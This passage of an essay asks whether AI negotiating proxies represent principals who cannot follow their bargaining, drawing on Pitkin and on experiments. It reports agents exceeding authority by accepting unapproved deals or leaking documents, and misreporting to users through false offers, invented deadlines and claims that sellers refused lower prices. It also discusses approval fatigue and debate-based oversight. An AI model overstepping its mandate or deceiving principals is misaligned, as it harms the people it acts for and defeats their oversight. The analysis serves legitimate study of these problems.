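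Most models asked their principals often enough to avoid a breach in most scenarios. In the other 2% to 23%, depending on the model, they accepted a deal without the required approval or shared a document without consent. For one model, Liu added ordinary software that blocked unauthorized commitments. This prevented nearly all the unapproved deals but did not prevent leaks, because the software did not inspect the proxy's messages.

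In 30% of the situations, the principal tightens her limit at the third turn. After such a change, 13% of the deals the models reached satisfied only the old limit. These deals are good evidence of unresponsiveness, because the proxy had received the new instruction and then acted against it. The deals that satisfied the new limit are weaker evidence of responsiveness, because some would have satisfied it even if the proxy had ignored the change.

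Asking the principal helps only if the question is accurate. Models sometimes asked her to approve an amount that the other side had not offered. Sixteen of the models did this in at most 7% of scenarios, and gpt-oss-20b did it in 27%. Some of these questions may have been harmless requests to approve a counter-offer, but others misstated the offer, so a principal who said yes would be consenting to terms that the other side had not proposed.

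A proxy must also recognise when its principal is speaking. Li and Shi found that their loyalty rules, which described the other party as an untrustworthy stranger, sometimes led a model to treat its own principal as that stranger. In a small test, the model wrongly refused the principal's request in 9 of 12 cases. Labelling each message to show whether the principal or a third party would read the reply reduced this to 3 of 12. The label still worked when the other party tried to fake it.

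Liu combines these requirements in a measure called faithful success. The proxy must reach a deal within the principal's limits if one is possible, and walk away if not. It must also stay within its authority and reveal none of her protected information. The best of the 17 models achieved this in 75% of scenarios and the worst in 6%, while a careful program that Liu wrote for comparison achieved it in 92%. Of the 13,755 deals the models made, 48% involved at least one breach, so a principal who sees only the signed agreement has little reason to assume that her proxy followed her instructions.

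Liu did not test larger commercial models, which might do better, and turned off or limited the models' private reasoning before each reply, which may have lowered their scores. The simulated principal is also unusually easy to heed. She expresses her wishes as numbers, answers every question immediately and always knows whether an offer is good enough. The café owner, by contrast, might have no view about the loading bay when her proxy asks, and might not understand what she would be giving up.

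## Whether a proxy represents a principal who cannot follow its bargaining

Unlike Liu's simulated principals, many real ones cannot tell whether an offer is good enough. Pitkin's formula seems to imply that nobody represents them, however well their proxies bargain.

### The argument

The argument has three premises:

1. A proxy represents a principal substantively only if it is responsive to her.
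2. Responsiveness requires that she can form wishes about what the proxy does in her name, and that those wishes could change it.
3. A principal who cannot follow the bargaining cannot form such wishes.

If all three are true, an authorized proxy can win an excellent deal for such a principal without representing her in the substantive sense.

Pitkin's text supports the first two premises, since she requires the represented person to be capable of judgment and to have wishes that could matter. Near the end of the book she asks for "a constant condition of responsiveness", which means the representative must always be ready to respond but need not always be responding. Silence is therefore compatible with representation only if the silent person could have spoken, which a patient under anaesthetic, for example, could not.

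The third premise goes beyond Pitkin. Her example of Jones, who is bad with figures, even seems to count against it, since she takes for granted that someone can represent him at a financial conference. But the argument depends on how much Jones would understand if his representative explained the decision to him, which Pitkin doesn't specify.

### Four versions of Jones

Suppose the conference ends with Jones borrowing $200,000 for his business. His inability could take at least four forms, from mild to severe.

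| What Jones cannot do | What he can still object to |
|---|---|
| He could not do the work, but he follows an explanation of it | Any step, once someone explains it |
| He follows the terms but not the path to them | The deal on offer |
| He follows neither the terms nor the path | A result that he can see clashes with one of his aims |
| He cannot tell when to object | Nothing in particular |

In the mildest case, Jones could not have compared the lenders himself, but he understands why his representative preferred one of them and can say if the reason is bad. If he understands only the terms, he knows that he would repay the loan over ten years at 6%, and he can refuse it, but he doesn't know why his representative began by asking for a variable rate or whether the lender would have accepted 5.5%.

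If he follows neither, he cannot understand the loan agreement. He still knows that he needs the money by spring and wants to keep his house out of the deal, so he can say no when his representative mentions that the house is security for the loan. In the last case, several terms together put the house at risk, but none of them mentions it and nobody tells him. He can still say "stop", but he is as likely to say it after a good move as after a bad one, so his objections carry no information about the bargaining.

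In *Representation*, Brito Vieira and Runciman (2008) distinguish two kinds of incapacity. A client who hires a lawyer for a complex transaction could not carry it out alone, but can appoint the lawyer and presumably dismiss him. A small child cannot appoint or dismiss a representative. All four versions of Jones are like the client. The last is odd because he has full power to dismiss his representative but never learns of a reason to use it.

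The severity of the problem also depends on the negotiation. An accountant who could follow any loan negotiation might be unable to follow one over a patent licence. A firm can follow a contract that none of its employees could follow alone, if its engineers check the specifications and its lawyers check the liability terms.

### A deal she can check and one she cannot

A lamp maker is selling 1,000 desk lamps to a chain of shops. She has asked for payment in 30 days, though her proxy's mandate lets it accept up to 60. The chain offers $100 a lamp and payment in 30 days, with an exclusivity clause that would stop her from selling the same lamp elsewhere. She expects the clause to cost her $3,000. The proxy offers to accept payment in 60 days if the chain raises the price to $106 and drops the clause, and the chain agrees.

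The lamp maker borrows at 12% a year, or about 1% a month, so waiting another month for $106,000 costs her $1,060.

| Change | Effect on the lamp maker |
|---|---|
| Price rises by $6 on 1,000 lamps | +$6,000 |
| Chain drops the exclusivity clause | +$3,000 |
| Payment arrives a month later | −$1,060 |
| Total | +$7,940 |

The proxy has gone against one of the lamp maker's wishes. Pitkin allows this if the representative has a good reason based on the principal's interest, and here the reason is arithmetic that the lamp maker can check with a calculator.

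She may also know something that the proxy doesn't. If she has to pay wages on day 45 and her bank won't lend her any more, the 1% a month is the rate on a loan she cannot get, and she can tell the proxy to go back to 30 days. Or she may have heard that the chain is in trouble. If it collapsed in the second month, she could lose the whole payment, so the trade is worthwhile only if the chance of such a loss is below about 7.5% ($7,940 ÷ $106,000). She can judge that chance, and her judgment could change the contract.

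Now suppose the chain wants a three-year supply agreement with 400 clauses, and the proxy's changes to them leave her better off by the same $7,940. One clause ties the price of a lamp to the cost of steel, another caps the increase, and a third lets the chain cancel once the price reaches the cap. The value of each depends on the others. Even if clauses affected one another only in pairs, the value of the agreement to her would be

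V = Σᵢ vᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ wᵢⱼ

Here vᵢ is the value of clause i by itself, and wᵢⱼ is the value that clauses i and j add or remove in combination. In the simple sale, the only combination that matters is the later payment with the higher price, which costs her an extra month's interest on $6,000, or $60. With 400 clauses there are 79,800 pairs. If she spent a minute on each, she would need 1,330 hours, or about eight months of full-time work, and she would still miss the effect of the steel clauses, which depends on all three together.

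Her mandate covers both contracts, and by assumption both serve her interest equally well, but objecting to the second is much less useful to her. Suppose she asks the proxy to strike out the cancellation clause because it looks harsh. The chain may have agreed to link the price to steel only in return for that clause, so a proxy that cares about her interest will resist. The proxy may be right, and if it gives in, she may lose more than she gains, but she cannot judge either. She also could not tell this contract from one that left her $7,940 worse off.

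The proxy may be the same software in both negotiations, equally ready to change course when the principal gives it reason to. But responsiveness also depends on the principal, because a proxy cannot respond to wishes that she is in no position to form.

### Whether consent to be bound is enough

A critic could reject the first premise and say that representation requires only consent, not responsiveness. Agency law seems to support this view. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) quotes a description of agency as "an authority or capacity in one person to create legal relations" between a principal and third parties. Principals who want to escape a contract typically argue that no agency existed or that the agent exceeded its limits, and neither argument depends on whether the principal understood the bargaining.

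This position has more than legal convenience in its favour. The lamp maker is an adult who would rather design lamps than read contracts. She knew she wouldn't understand the steel clauses and decided to trust the proxy anyway. It seems condescending to tell her that she therefore has no representative. Patients can make a similar choice. British doctors normally have to tell patients about the risks of a treatment, but *A reasonable patient*, an article from the medical defence organisation MDDUS, lists an exception for patients who have made clear that they don't want to know.

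Brito Vieira and Runciman also argue that acting in someone's interest is neither necessary nor sufficient for representing that person. A lawyer who mishandles a case still represents the client until the client sacks him. Someone who gives money to a beggar acts in the beggar's interest but does not become his representative.

Brito Vieira and Runciman's example of a lawyer who bungles a case is a good counterexample to the idea that a bad result cancels representation. The example does less to show that consent is enough, because they also hold that the principal must have a presence in what the representative does. The principal asserts that presence by objecting, and her objections are decisive. If a client insists on pleading not guilty, her lawyer has to go along with it, even if he has good reason to think that a guilty plea would serve her better. Even an incompetent lawyer has to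 follow her objections, so the example arguably supports the first premise.

(Brito Vieira and Runciman are stricter here than Pitkin, who lets a representative resist a wish for a good reason. On their account, if the lamp maker had insisted on payment in 30 days, that would have settled the matter, although it would have cost her $7,940.)

Mansbridge's gyroscopic representation is a better counterexample. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gyroscopic representatives "look within" and act on their own thoughts and experience. Voters choose them for their shared commitments, and they need not respond to voters' current preferences. But a proxy has no such commitments before someone briefs it. When the briefing doesn't cover a question, the proxy relies on its developer's training, which the lamp maker didn't choose and probably couldn't describe.

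The law also requires more of an agent than valid authority. A principal who sets a limit of $100 and a delivery time of 10 a.m. has left out much of what she cares about. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that the duty of loyalty is meant to fill such gaps by requiring the agent to act for the principal's benefit in everything it does for her. The lamp maker's consent therefore makes her the one who owes the chain its lamps, but it doesn't determine what the proxy owes her. The duty of loyalty mainly protects her interest, though, and a proxy could act for her benefit throughout without ever being open to her objections.

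On the formalistic view, consent is enough for every version of Jones. Consent works less well as a reply on behalf of the substantive view, and it works best there when the principal's inability is mildest. A principal who could follow an explanation but prefers not to hear one can change her mind at any time, so her continued silence is some evidence that she is content. The Jones who cannot tell when to object also consented, but nothing that happens in the negotiation could prompt him to reconsider.

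### Whether her informed wishes are enough

Another critic would keep the requirement of responsiveness but deny that the lamp maker has to form any wishes herself. Perhaps the proxy only has to do what she would want if she understood all 400 clauses. Similarly, when a patient is unconscious, relatives ask what he would have wanted, and most people think this respects him. Pitkin seems to allow this, since she requires only that the principal's wishes be "potentially there".

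A lot depends on how much would have to change before the principal had the wish. The café owner would form a view about her loading bay as soon as someone asked her. The Jones who can follow explanations might need ten minutes. The lamp maker would need months of study and some training in contract law. In her case, the proxy would be responding to a person who does not exist, and it would have to infer that person's wishes from what a sensible lamp maker with her aims would choose, which is very close to working out what is in her interest.

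If a proxy could be responsive just by doing what its principal would want if well informed, Pitkin's requirement of responsiveness would add almost nothing to her requirement that a representative act in the interest of the represented. A guardian would also meet the requirement by doing what a toddler would want if the toddler were grown up and well informed.

The critic can answer, it seems rightly, that a principal's informed wishes are still distinct from her interests. Two lamp makers with identical finances might both understand the agreement perfectly and want different things from it. One hates depending on a single buyer, while the other likes knowing her income three years ahead. A proxy that finds out which preference its principal has, and bargains accordingly, responds to her as a particular person.

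But the proxy can be wrong about what the lamp maker would want, and somebody has to be able to correct it. The employees in Anthropic's book-trading experiment could see where a proxy had misjudged their tastes, but the lamp maker cannot tell whether her proxy has misjudged how she would feel about a cap on steel costs.

An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out a related gap in Pitkin's theory, which never adequately explains how to identify what is objectively in someone's interest. Pitkin turns instead to the reasons representatives give when they go against people's wishes, so it matters more that the principal, or someone else, can tell a good reason from a bad one.

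Hypothetical wishes are therefore most useful when a short explanation would be enough for the principal to form an actual wish. The proxy can then act on its best guess when she is busy, and anyone who doubts the guess can explain the point to her and ask. A principal who cannot tell when to object cannot provide this check.

### Clients of lawyers and patients of surgeons

The third premise looks the weakest, because people constantly form wishes about professional work that they cannot follow. Under the American Bar Association's comments on its model rules, which appear in the New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Rule 1.4. Client Communications*, a lawyer negotiating for a client should review all the important provisions with her before making an agreement, if there is time, but ordinarily need not describe the negotiation strategy in detail. The client should know enough to take an intelligent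 part in decisions about her objectives and how to pursue them, "to the extent the client is willing and able to do so". By this standard, the Jones who can follow the terms but not the bargaining that produced them is an ordinary client.

Medical law draws a similar line. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a doctor who had not warned a pregnant woman of a substantial risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. According to the official summary (The National Archives, 2015), doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about the material risks of a treatment and about any sensible alternatives. A risk is material if a sensible patient in the same situation would probably care about it, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. The court added that percentages alone cannot settle how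 significant a risk is, and that the doctor has to talk with the patient to advise her.

None of this requires the patient to understand surgery. Medical Protection's *New judgment on patient consent* explains that an older standard, the Bolam test, still applies to other negligence claims. Under that test, the court considers whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the doctor did. Roughly, the patient decides which risks are worth taking, and other doctors judge the technique.

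According to MDDUS, the court in *Montgomery* also said that information must be comprehensible and that doctors don't fulfil their duty by bombarding a patient with technical details. A proxy that sent the lamp maker all 400 clauses would be doing something similar. It would do better to tell her that the chain can cancel in the second year if steel becomes much more expensive. Even a 2% chance of that could matter a great deal to her if the chain is her biggest customer.

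A surgeon doesn't represent a patient by operating on her. Brito Vieira and Runciman point out that representation needs an audience, a third party for whom the represented person is present, and an operation normally has none. The surgeon's case shows only that a person can have relevant wishes about work she cannot follow, while the lawyer's case shows that such wishes can be enough for representation.

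Experiments suggest that the same can be true of AI proxies. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight language models and seven games, such as selling a used car. In some negotiations, another model played a user who could brief the agent, answer its questions and approve or reject the final deal. These simulated users never saw the messages between the two agents, yet their agents earned 13.7% more on average than agents that worked alone from a written description of the same preferences.

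The gain depended on how much the users contributed. It was 7.0% when they took part properly only in the opening consultation, and there was none when they sent only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you". A principal can therefore change the result without following the bargaining that leads to it. But these users knew exactly what every possible deal was worth to them, so they resemble the Jones who follows the terms. Their involvement also made no significant difference in two games in which the parties divided several kinds of goods and could both gain from the right trades, and a contract with 400 clauses is more like those games than like the sale of a car.

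### Where the comparison with an AI fails

A client can sensibly trust a lawyer whose work she doesn't understand, partly because other people do understand it. Lawyers share standards for what a competent negotiator does and what a client needs to hear. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), the US standards agency NIST announced an initiative for AI agents in February 2026 whose priority areas are identity, authorization and security. Standards in these areas could help establish that a proxy really was the lamp maker's and kept to its mandate, but not whether accepting the cancellation clause was competent bargaining. This gap may be temporary, since people could write standards for that too.

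Professional peers may be harder to replace. The Bolam test depends on other practitioners who do the same work and can say what they would have done. A proxy's closest peers are other models, which may share its training and therefore its mistakes. Human negotiators can also review its work, without considering all 79,800 pairs of clauses. A solicitor who drafts a long supply agreement doesn't consider every pair either. She relies on standard forms and on experience of which clauses cause trouble, and a second solicitor with similar experience can read her file and tell the client whether the deal was sensible. The review becomes harder if the proxy found its trades in a way no human negotiator would recognise.

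A reviewer would also want to know what the proxy knew. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports an argument by Kolt, a legal scholar, that it is hard to determine what AI agents know and what they ought to know. This makes it difficult to apply the duty to disclose material facts to the principal. If a solicitor had read that the chain was closing shops and did not tell the lamp maker, her emails might prove it, and a court could question her. If the same news had been in a model's training data, it is unclear whether that would count as knowing it.

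Keeping complete records does not guarantee that anyone can check them. Tallam (2026), in *The Khipu Problem*, compares AI logs with khipus, the knotted cords on which the Incas kept records. The khipus outlasted the institution that could read them. Tallam distinguishes between missing, ambiguous and structurally unreadable evidence. In the lamp maker's case, the messages between the two proxies might be missing, or a log might show that she approved a draft but not which one. Or every record might survive, spread across the main model, a pricing tool and a search service, with nobody able to tell which of them led the proxy to accept the cap on steel costs. A surgeon's notes avoid some of this difficulty because they are written for other clinicians to read. Tallam's argument is conceptual and does not show how often these problems occur.

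The comparison also assumes that clients and patients are told the truth. Pan and colleagues found that agents misbehaved towards their own users in 14.3% of games. An agent might report an offer of $52 when it was $48, or say it had sent a counter-offer when it had not. One told its user that it would close the deal unless she objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. The bar association's comments forbid lawyers to withhold information for their own interest or convenience. Some lawyers do it anyway, and the experiment did not measure a human rate for comparison. The agents' misbehaviour in the games was uncorrelated with their results, so a principal cannot infer from a good deal that her proxy told her the truth about it.

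These failures matter a great deal when Jones can follow neither the terms nor the bargaining that led to them, because he has only a summary to rely on. If he could follow an explanation and test it against what he knows, they would matter little.

### Which principals a proxy represents

The lamp maker can argue that the proxy represents her because she is no worse placed than most clients. She said what she wanted, heard about the terms that matter to her, and could have refused the deal. If that isn't enough, then almost no one who hires a lawyer for something complicated is represented. Pitkin's standard is also undemanding, since it requires only that the principal have potential wishes and that the representative be ready to respond to them.

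This case is convincing for a principal who can follow an explanation, and nearly as convincing for one who follows only the terms. The second principal, however, has no way to object to weak bargaining. In Anthropic's office market, the stronger model sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 after asking for $60 and attracting several bidders. In a parallel run, the weaker model asked for $40 and accepted $35 after a buyer bargained. An owner who saw only the second sale would understand the price and could turn it down, but she would have no reason to suspect that another proxy could have got $30 more. The weaker proxy still represented her, as a mediocre lawyer still represents a client.

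If the principal can follow neither the terms nor how the proxy reached them, whether it represents her depends on the account she receives. If the account is true and covers the terms that affect her aims, she can object to those terms. If it is false or omits them, she cannot tell when to object, and probably doesn't know that she can't.

The case against representation is strongest for a principal in that last position. According to the abstract of *Political Representation*, Pitkin thought that a representative should never be an independent expert. A proxy is in effect an independent expert if its principal cannot tell when to object, even if it would listen to her objections. It may serve her very well, but people can benefit from the work of an engineer or a good doctor without being represented by them, and the lamp maker's $7,940 would be the same kind of benefit.

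Brito Vieira and Runciman offer a way to resist this conclusion. They adapt Pitkin's condition so that somebody must be able to object, though not necessarily the person represented. Parents who appoint a trustee for their child, for example, can complain that the trustee is neglecting the child's interest. Similarly, the lamp maker's accountant might follow the steel clauses and object to them on her behalf.

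This would give her interest a presence independent of the proxy's reports about it. But Brito Vieira and Runciman accept that, once other people can object, they may compete over whose objections count. That is unavoidable with a child, but the lamp maker is an adult with wishes of her own. On Pitkin's view, the accountant's objections therefore make the proxy responsive to her only if they express something she wants or would recognise as a reason; otherwise, the accountant is just a second expert looking after her.

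The answer can also vary within a single contract. If the lamp maker has wages to pay on day 45, she can make the proxy hold out for payment in 30 days, however many clauses the agreement has. The proxy represents her on that point, but it may only be taking care of her on the steel clauses.

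## Ways a proxy might stay responsive to a principal who cannot follow it

The lamp maker cannot form wishes about the steel clauses, but a developer could still try to build a proxy responsive to her. The proxy could predict her wishes, explain its trades in her terms, bring some decisions back to her, or submit its work to a second AI. Any of these might get her a better deal, but they make the proxy responsive in Pitkin's sense only if her own wishes and objections can then change what it does.

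### Predicting what she wants

*AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a proxy that predicts a citizen's views from her voting history and her conversations with it. If these make her position on a ballot question clear, the proxy need not consult her. Otherwise it asks her. It can also guess her answer to a new question and check the guess with her. A wrong guess shows that the proxy should consult her more often and helps her judge how far to rely on it. Schneier and Sanders regard a proxy that votes for people as far more speculative than one that advises them.

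The philosopher Philip Pettit draws a distinction that helps explain what prediction provides. A responsive deputy does what its principal wants because the principal wants it. An indicative proxy thinks like its principal, so its decisions are evidence of what the principal would decide. Pettit's "proxy" is narrower than "AI proxy", which covers any AI that negotiates for someone. An indicative proxy and its principal can agree without either controlling the other, just as two clocks can show the same time.

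A deputy and a predictive model differ when the principal changes her mind. Suppose a model built in March correctly predicts that the lamp maker would accept the cap on steel costs. In April she loses another customer and becomes more cautious. A deputy would change course when she told it to, but the model would still accept the cap based on her preferences in March. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, make this criticism of projects that predict voters' preferences from an initial survey. Asking people again would help, but they add that people also revise their views by engaging with those who disagree with them. This matters more in politics than in a sale of lamps, though a principal's wishes can also change during bargaining, for example when she hears why the chain wants exclusivity.

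Predictions about individuals have also been weaker than their headline accuracy suggests. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins, which are models of particular people, by giving language models each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then put new questions to both the people and their twins in 19 studies. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between the two answers as a fraction of the scale's range. A twin that answers 6 when its person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833.

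| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts, such as age and income | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The hundreds of extra answers did not make the twins significantly more accurate than the 14 demographic facts alone. They did improve the correlation, which measures how well the twins captured differences between people, but Peng and colleagues compare a correlation of 0.20 to the one between height and intelligence.

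A model can score well on accuracy without using any information about the individual. Suppose a third of café owners answer 3 on a seven-point scale, a third answer 4 and a third answer 5. A model that always answers 4 has an accuracy of 0.89, but its answers don't distinguish one owner from another. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports the same problem with personality tests, where many models stayed close to the population average.

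Other twins have done better. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites interview-based twins that scored 0.83 on a general social survey, compared with 0.74 for models given only demographics. These scores are relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. The interview-based twins scored 0.66 in economic games, which are closer to bargaining. Newer models may improve on all these figures.

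Even a perfect twin would not by itself represent the lamp maker. In Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, the political scientist Henry Farrell applies Pitkin's descriptive view to assemblies of citizens chosen to resemble the public. He quotes Pitkin's remark that this kind of representing is "not an 'acting for' but a giving of information about". Such an assembly gives information about what the public thinks, but the public has not delegated any decision to it, and it does not report back to them.

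The same is true of a digital twin, because accurate information about a person can help someone act for her or against her. The chain of shops could build a twin of the lamp maker to work out how far she will give way. Even if it were identical to the twin her own proxy uses, nobody would say that the chain's copy represents her.

Farrell also quotes Pitkin as saying that, on the descriptive view, there can be no representation where there is no information to give. The lamp maker has no wish about the cap on steel costs, so a twin has nothing to report. The twin can only estimate what she would want if she understood the cap, and she cannot correct the estimate.

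Prediction is more useful for choosing what to ask her. If the proxy predicts that she would dislike depending on one buyer, it can ask her about that, and her answer can change the contract. But it should ask neutrally. Schneier and Sanders warn that people who start to believe an AI's version of their preferences could lose their own convictions, and a busy principal may agree with a confident guess. An accurate twin could also copy her mistakes, as an imitator of Pitkin's Jones would.

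### Explaining the deal in her own terms

A proxy could tell the lamp maker what it proposes to give up, what she would get in return and why it thinks she would want the trade, instead of guessing her wishes. For the steel clauses, it might tell her that the chain could leave in the second year if steel became much more expensive, and that in return her price would rise with the cost of steel until then. It might add that it favours this trade because she said she cared more about her profit on each lamp than about guaranteed orders.

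The principal cannot check how all 400 clauses interact, but she can reply to the proxy's reason. Perhaps she was thinking of small orders when she said it, and this chain would account for half her sales. Her reply would give a responsive proxy a new reason to reopen the cancellation clause. The proxy has to report to her before it commits her to the contract. After that, the same conversation is deliberative accountability and can influence only the next contract.

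The proxy's report to the principal should also cover how it has described her to the other side, which she can judge without understanding the clauses. In the negotiations run by Pan and colleagues, one simulated user called its preference "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the other side that it was non-negotiable. Agents presented a flexible preference as fixed in 17% of negotiations with a user present, compared with 3% without one. This tactic did little to improve results. A principal who wants to keep a good relationship with a customer would want to know that her proxy had used it.

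Models differ greatly in how truthfully they report to their users. In the same experiment, the share of negotiations in which agents gave their users false or incomplete information ranged from 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5. One agent pressed its user to accept by claiming that the seller refused to go any lower, which the seller had not said. Software could prevent some of these errors by copying the other side's offers directly from its messages. This would also stop models from asking the principal to approve offers that the other side had not made, a mistake that Liu found. Copying offers would not show whether the proxy's stated reasons actually drove its decisions.

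A true report can be useless if it describes actions without their effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the agent asked for approval by showing a technical command without explaining what it would do to the files. Even a short, routine-looking command can run a script that contains almost anything. A message asking the lamp maker to approve "clause 212 as amended" has the same fault. She can say yes or no, but neither answer expresses her wishes about losing her customer.

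If a proxy gives its principal a true report that she can understand, it can be responsive in Pitkin's sense on the points the report covers. But the proxy still chooses those points, and it may leave out the one the principal would have objected to.

### Reserved matters and checkpoints

The principal can limit the proxy's discretion by deciding in advance which decisions need her approval. Investors often do this with a company's directors by listing "reserved matters" that need the investors' consent. The lamp maker might set her aims and a minimum price, then reserve decisions about exclusivity, the chain's right to cancel and anything that puts her house at risk.

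Products for AI agents already have checkpoints of this kind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. User confirmation lets a person approve a proposed action, while return of control lets them change its details or add information before the agent goes ahead. Return of control is closer to what Pitkin asks for, because the lamp maker could use it to mention the wages due on day 45, which the proxy might never have asked about.

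People also seem more willing to object to a plan than to a single step. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding tool reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions. This suggests that people who accept nearly every step can still have wishes about the overall approach. It doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully, since most individual actions are routine and a plan offers more to disagree with.

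Frequent requests make people careless, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic measured this by having 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and changing one permission request in each session to ask for approval of a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was promoting the automated check, and the testers might have taken more care with their own projects.

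An automated check works well on dangerous commands because almost nobody wants them. It could also stop a proxy from accepting a price below the lamp maker's limit. But it can't settle whether she should risk losing a major customer for a better price, because that depends on what she wants. Her attention is worth saving for such questions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which models reviewers' fatigue instead of testing people, contrasts a reviewer who reads five requests carefully with one who has reached the three-hundredth and keeps clicking "approve".

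Rules set in advance save people little attention if they require the agent to ask about nearly everything. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a professional background in software as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Given the options "allow", "ask" and "never", they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules.

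The rules reduced the number of requests from 18 to 10.9 per person, but did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them. People with rules also blocked a smaller share of the unrequested actions, by 20 percentage points, than people who approved every action individually. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in the group with rules, participants had approved 133. Some may have wanted those actions once they saw them, in which case the agent was responding to a real wish. But it is impossible to tell from an approval alone whether someone wanted the action or was just clicking.

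*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) therefore warns against treating repeated approvals as evidence of what users will want in future, since they may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. A digital twin trained on the lamp maker's approvals might model how she behaves when she is tired rather than what she wants.

An opponent could exploit her fatigue. The *Singapore Consensus* mentions work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks meant to wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. The chain's proxy might propose forty trivial amendments so that she barely reads the forty-first. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes one defence, which is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the user catches them. The lamp maker's software could occasionally show her a draft that contains a term she has ruled out and that cannot be sent to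 the chain. If she approved it, that would show that her recent approvals meant little.

Reserving matters for the principal also works only if the proxy can recognise them. When no single loan term mentions Jones's house, a rule about "anything that puts my house at risk" protects him only if the proxy notices that the terms together create that risk. Yan tested a simpler form of this task, in which a language model classified 100 software tools by the kinds of action they could take. The model's classifications matched those of human reviewers on the main action for 90% of the tools, but on the complete set of actions for only 69%.

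### A second AI as reviewer or interpreter

A second AI could look for combinations that the proxy missed or left out of its report. The lamp maker might give it the draft contract, the messages and her list of reserved matters, and ask it what she should worry about. But she would then have to follow the reviewer, and if it is capable enough to check the proxy, she probably cannot check its work either. Adding a third AI to review the second would not help.

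The usual reply is that judging a dispute can be easier than judging the deal. Suppose the proxy says the contract is safe, and the reviewer says clauses 31, 88 and 212 together let the chain leave in the second year. The lamp maker can now ask both of them about three clauses instead of 400. An objection can be short and checkable even when a full assessment would take months. She learns much less if the reviewer raises no objection, because the contract may be safe or the reviewer may have missed something.

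Researchers have tested this idea as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Carro, Mester and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). In one, participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technical development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another, a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements and answered questions. Accuracy did not improve: it was 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

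An accuracy of 57.6% gives a lamp maker little assurance, since guessing would be right half the time. The participants started below 50% because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a mistaken belief about the topic. Combining several people's judgments worked better. When small groups voted after the debate, with votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. A firm could copy this by having several employees judge a contract dispute, but an owner working alone could not.

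The comparison with a single adviser may also make debate look better than it is, because the researchers assigned the adviser a false statement as often as a true one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used a fairer design. One AI solved a programming or logic problem and defended its answer. In the debate version, a critic also said whether it agreed with the answer. A weaker AI then judged whether the answer was correct.

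The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models, and made no difference in the other two. It helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its claims. In the other two pairings, the judge tended to summarise the critic's view as if it were testimony. Most of the improvement came from a single critique, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. If this holds for contracts, the lamp maker needs one good objection, and she needs to look up the clauses it cites. If she just believes whichever AI sounds surer, she is still trusting an AI without checking its claims, even with a second one to consult.

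Reviewers also make mistaken criticisms. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI and human reviews of papers from Nature and related journals. The AI reviewers raised more significant issues than the top-rated human reviewer, but were correct less often. The human's points were correct 92.3% of the time, and the AI reviewers' rates were 6 to 10 percentage points lower. Someone who knows the field can discard a mistaken criticism, but the lamp maker might give up a good clause because of one.

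Replacing her with a panel of AI judges would avoid that burden, but Carro and colleagues found mixed results. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a correct answer than a wrong one. In panels of different models, they were more likely to abandon a wrong answer, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. This is a reason to choose a reviewer from a different developer than the proxy's. But even a highly accurate panel would protect the lamp maker's interest without making the proxy responsive to her, because the panel's judgments would not depend on her wishes.

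A second AI does more for responsiveness when it acts as an interpreter. Suppose the two AIs agree about what the steel clauses do but disagree about whether she should accept them, because one assumes that she wants a steady income and the other that she hates depending on a single buyer. Only she can settle that, so the interpreter can ask her in a sentence, and her answer determines whether the proxy accepts them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) suggests a similar division of labour for checking facts, in which people concentrate on the cases where they still do better than the AI. In a negotiation, those cases will often be questions about the principal's life and aims.

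### What responsiveness costs

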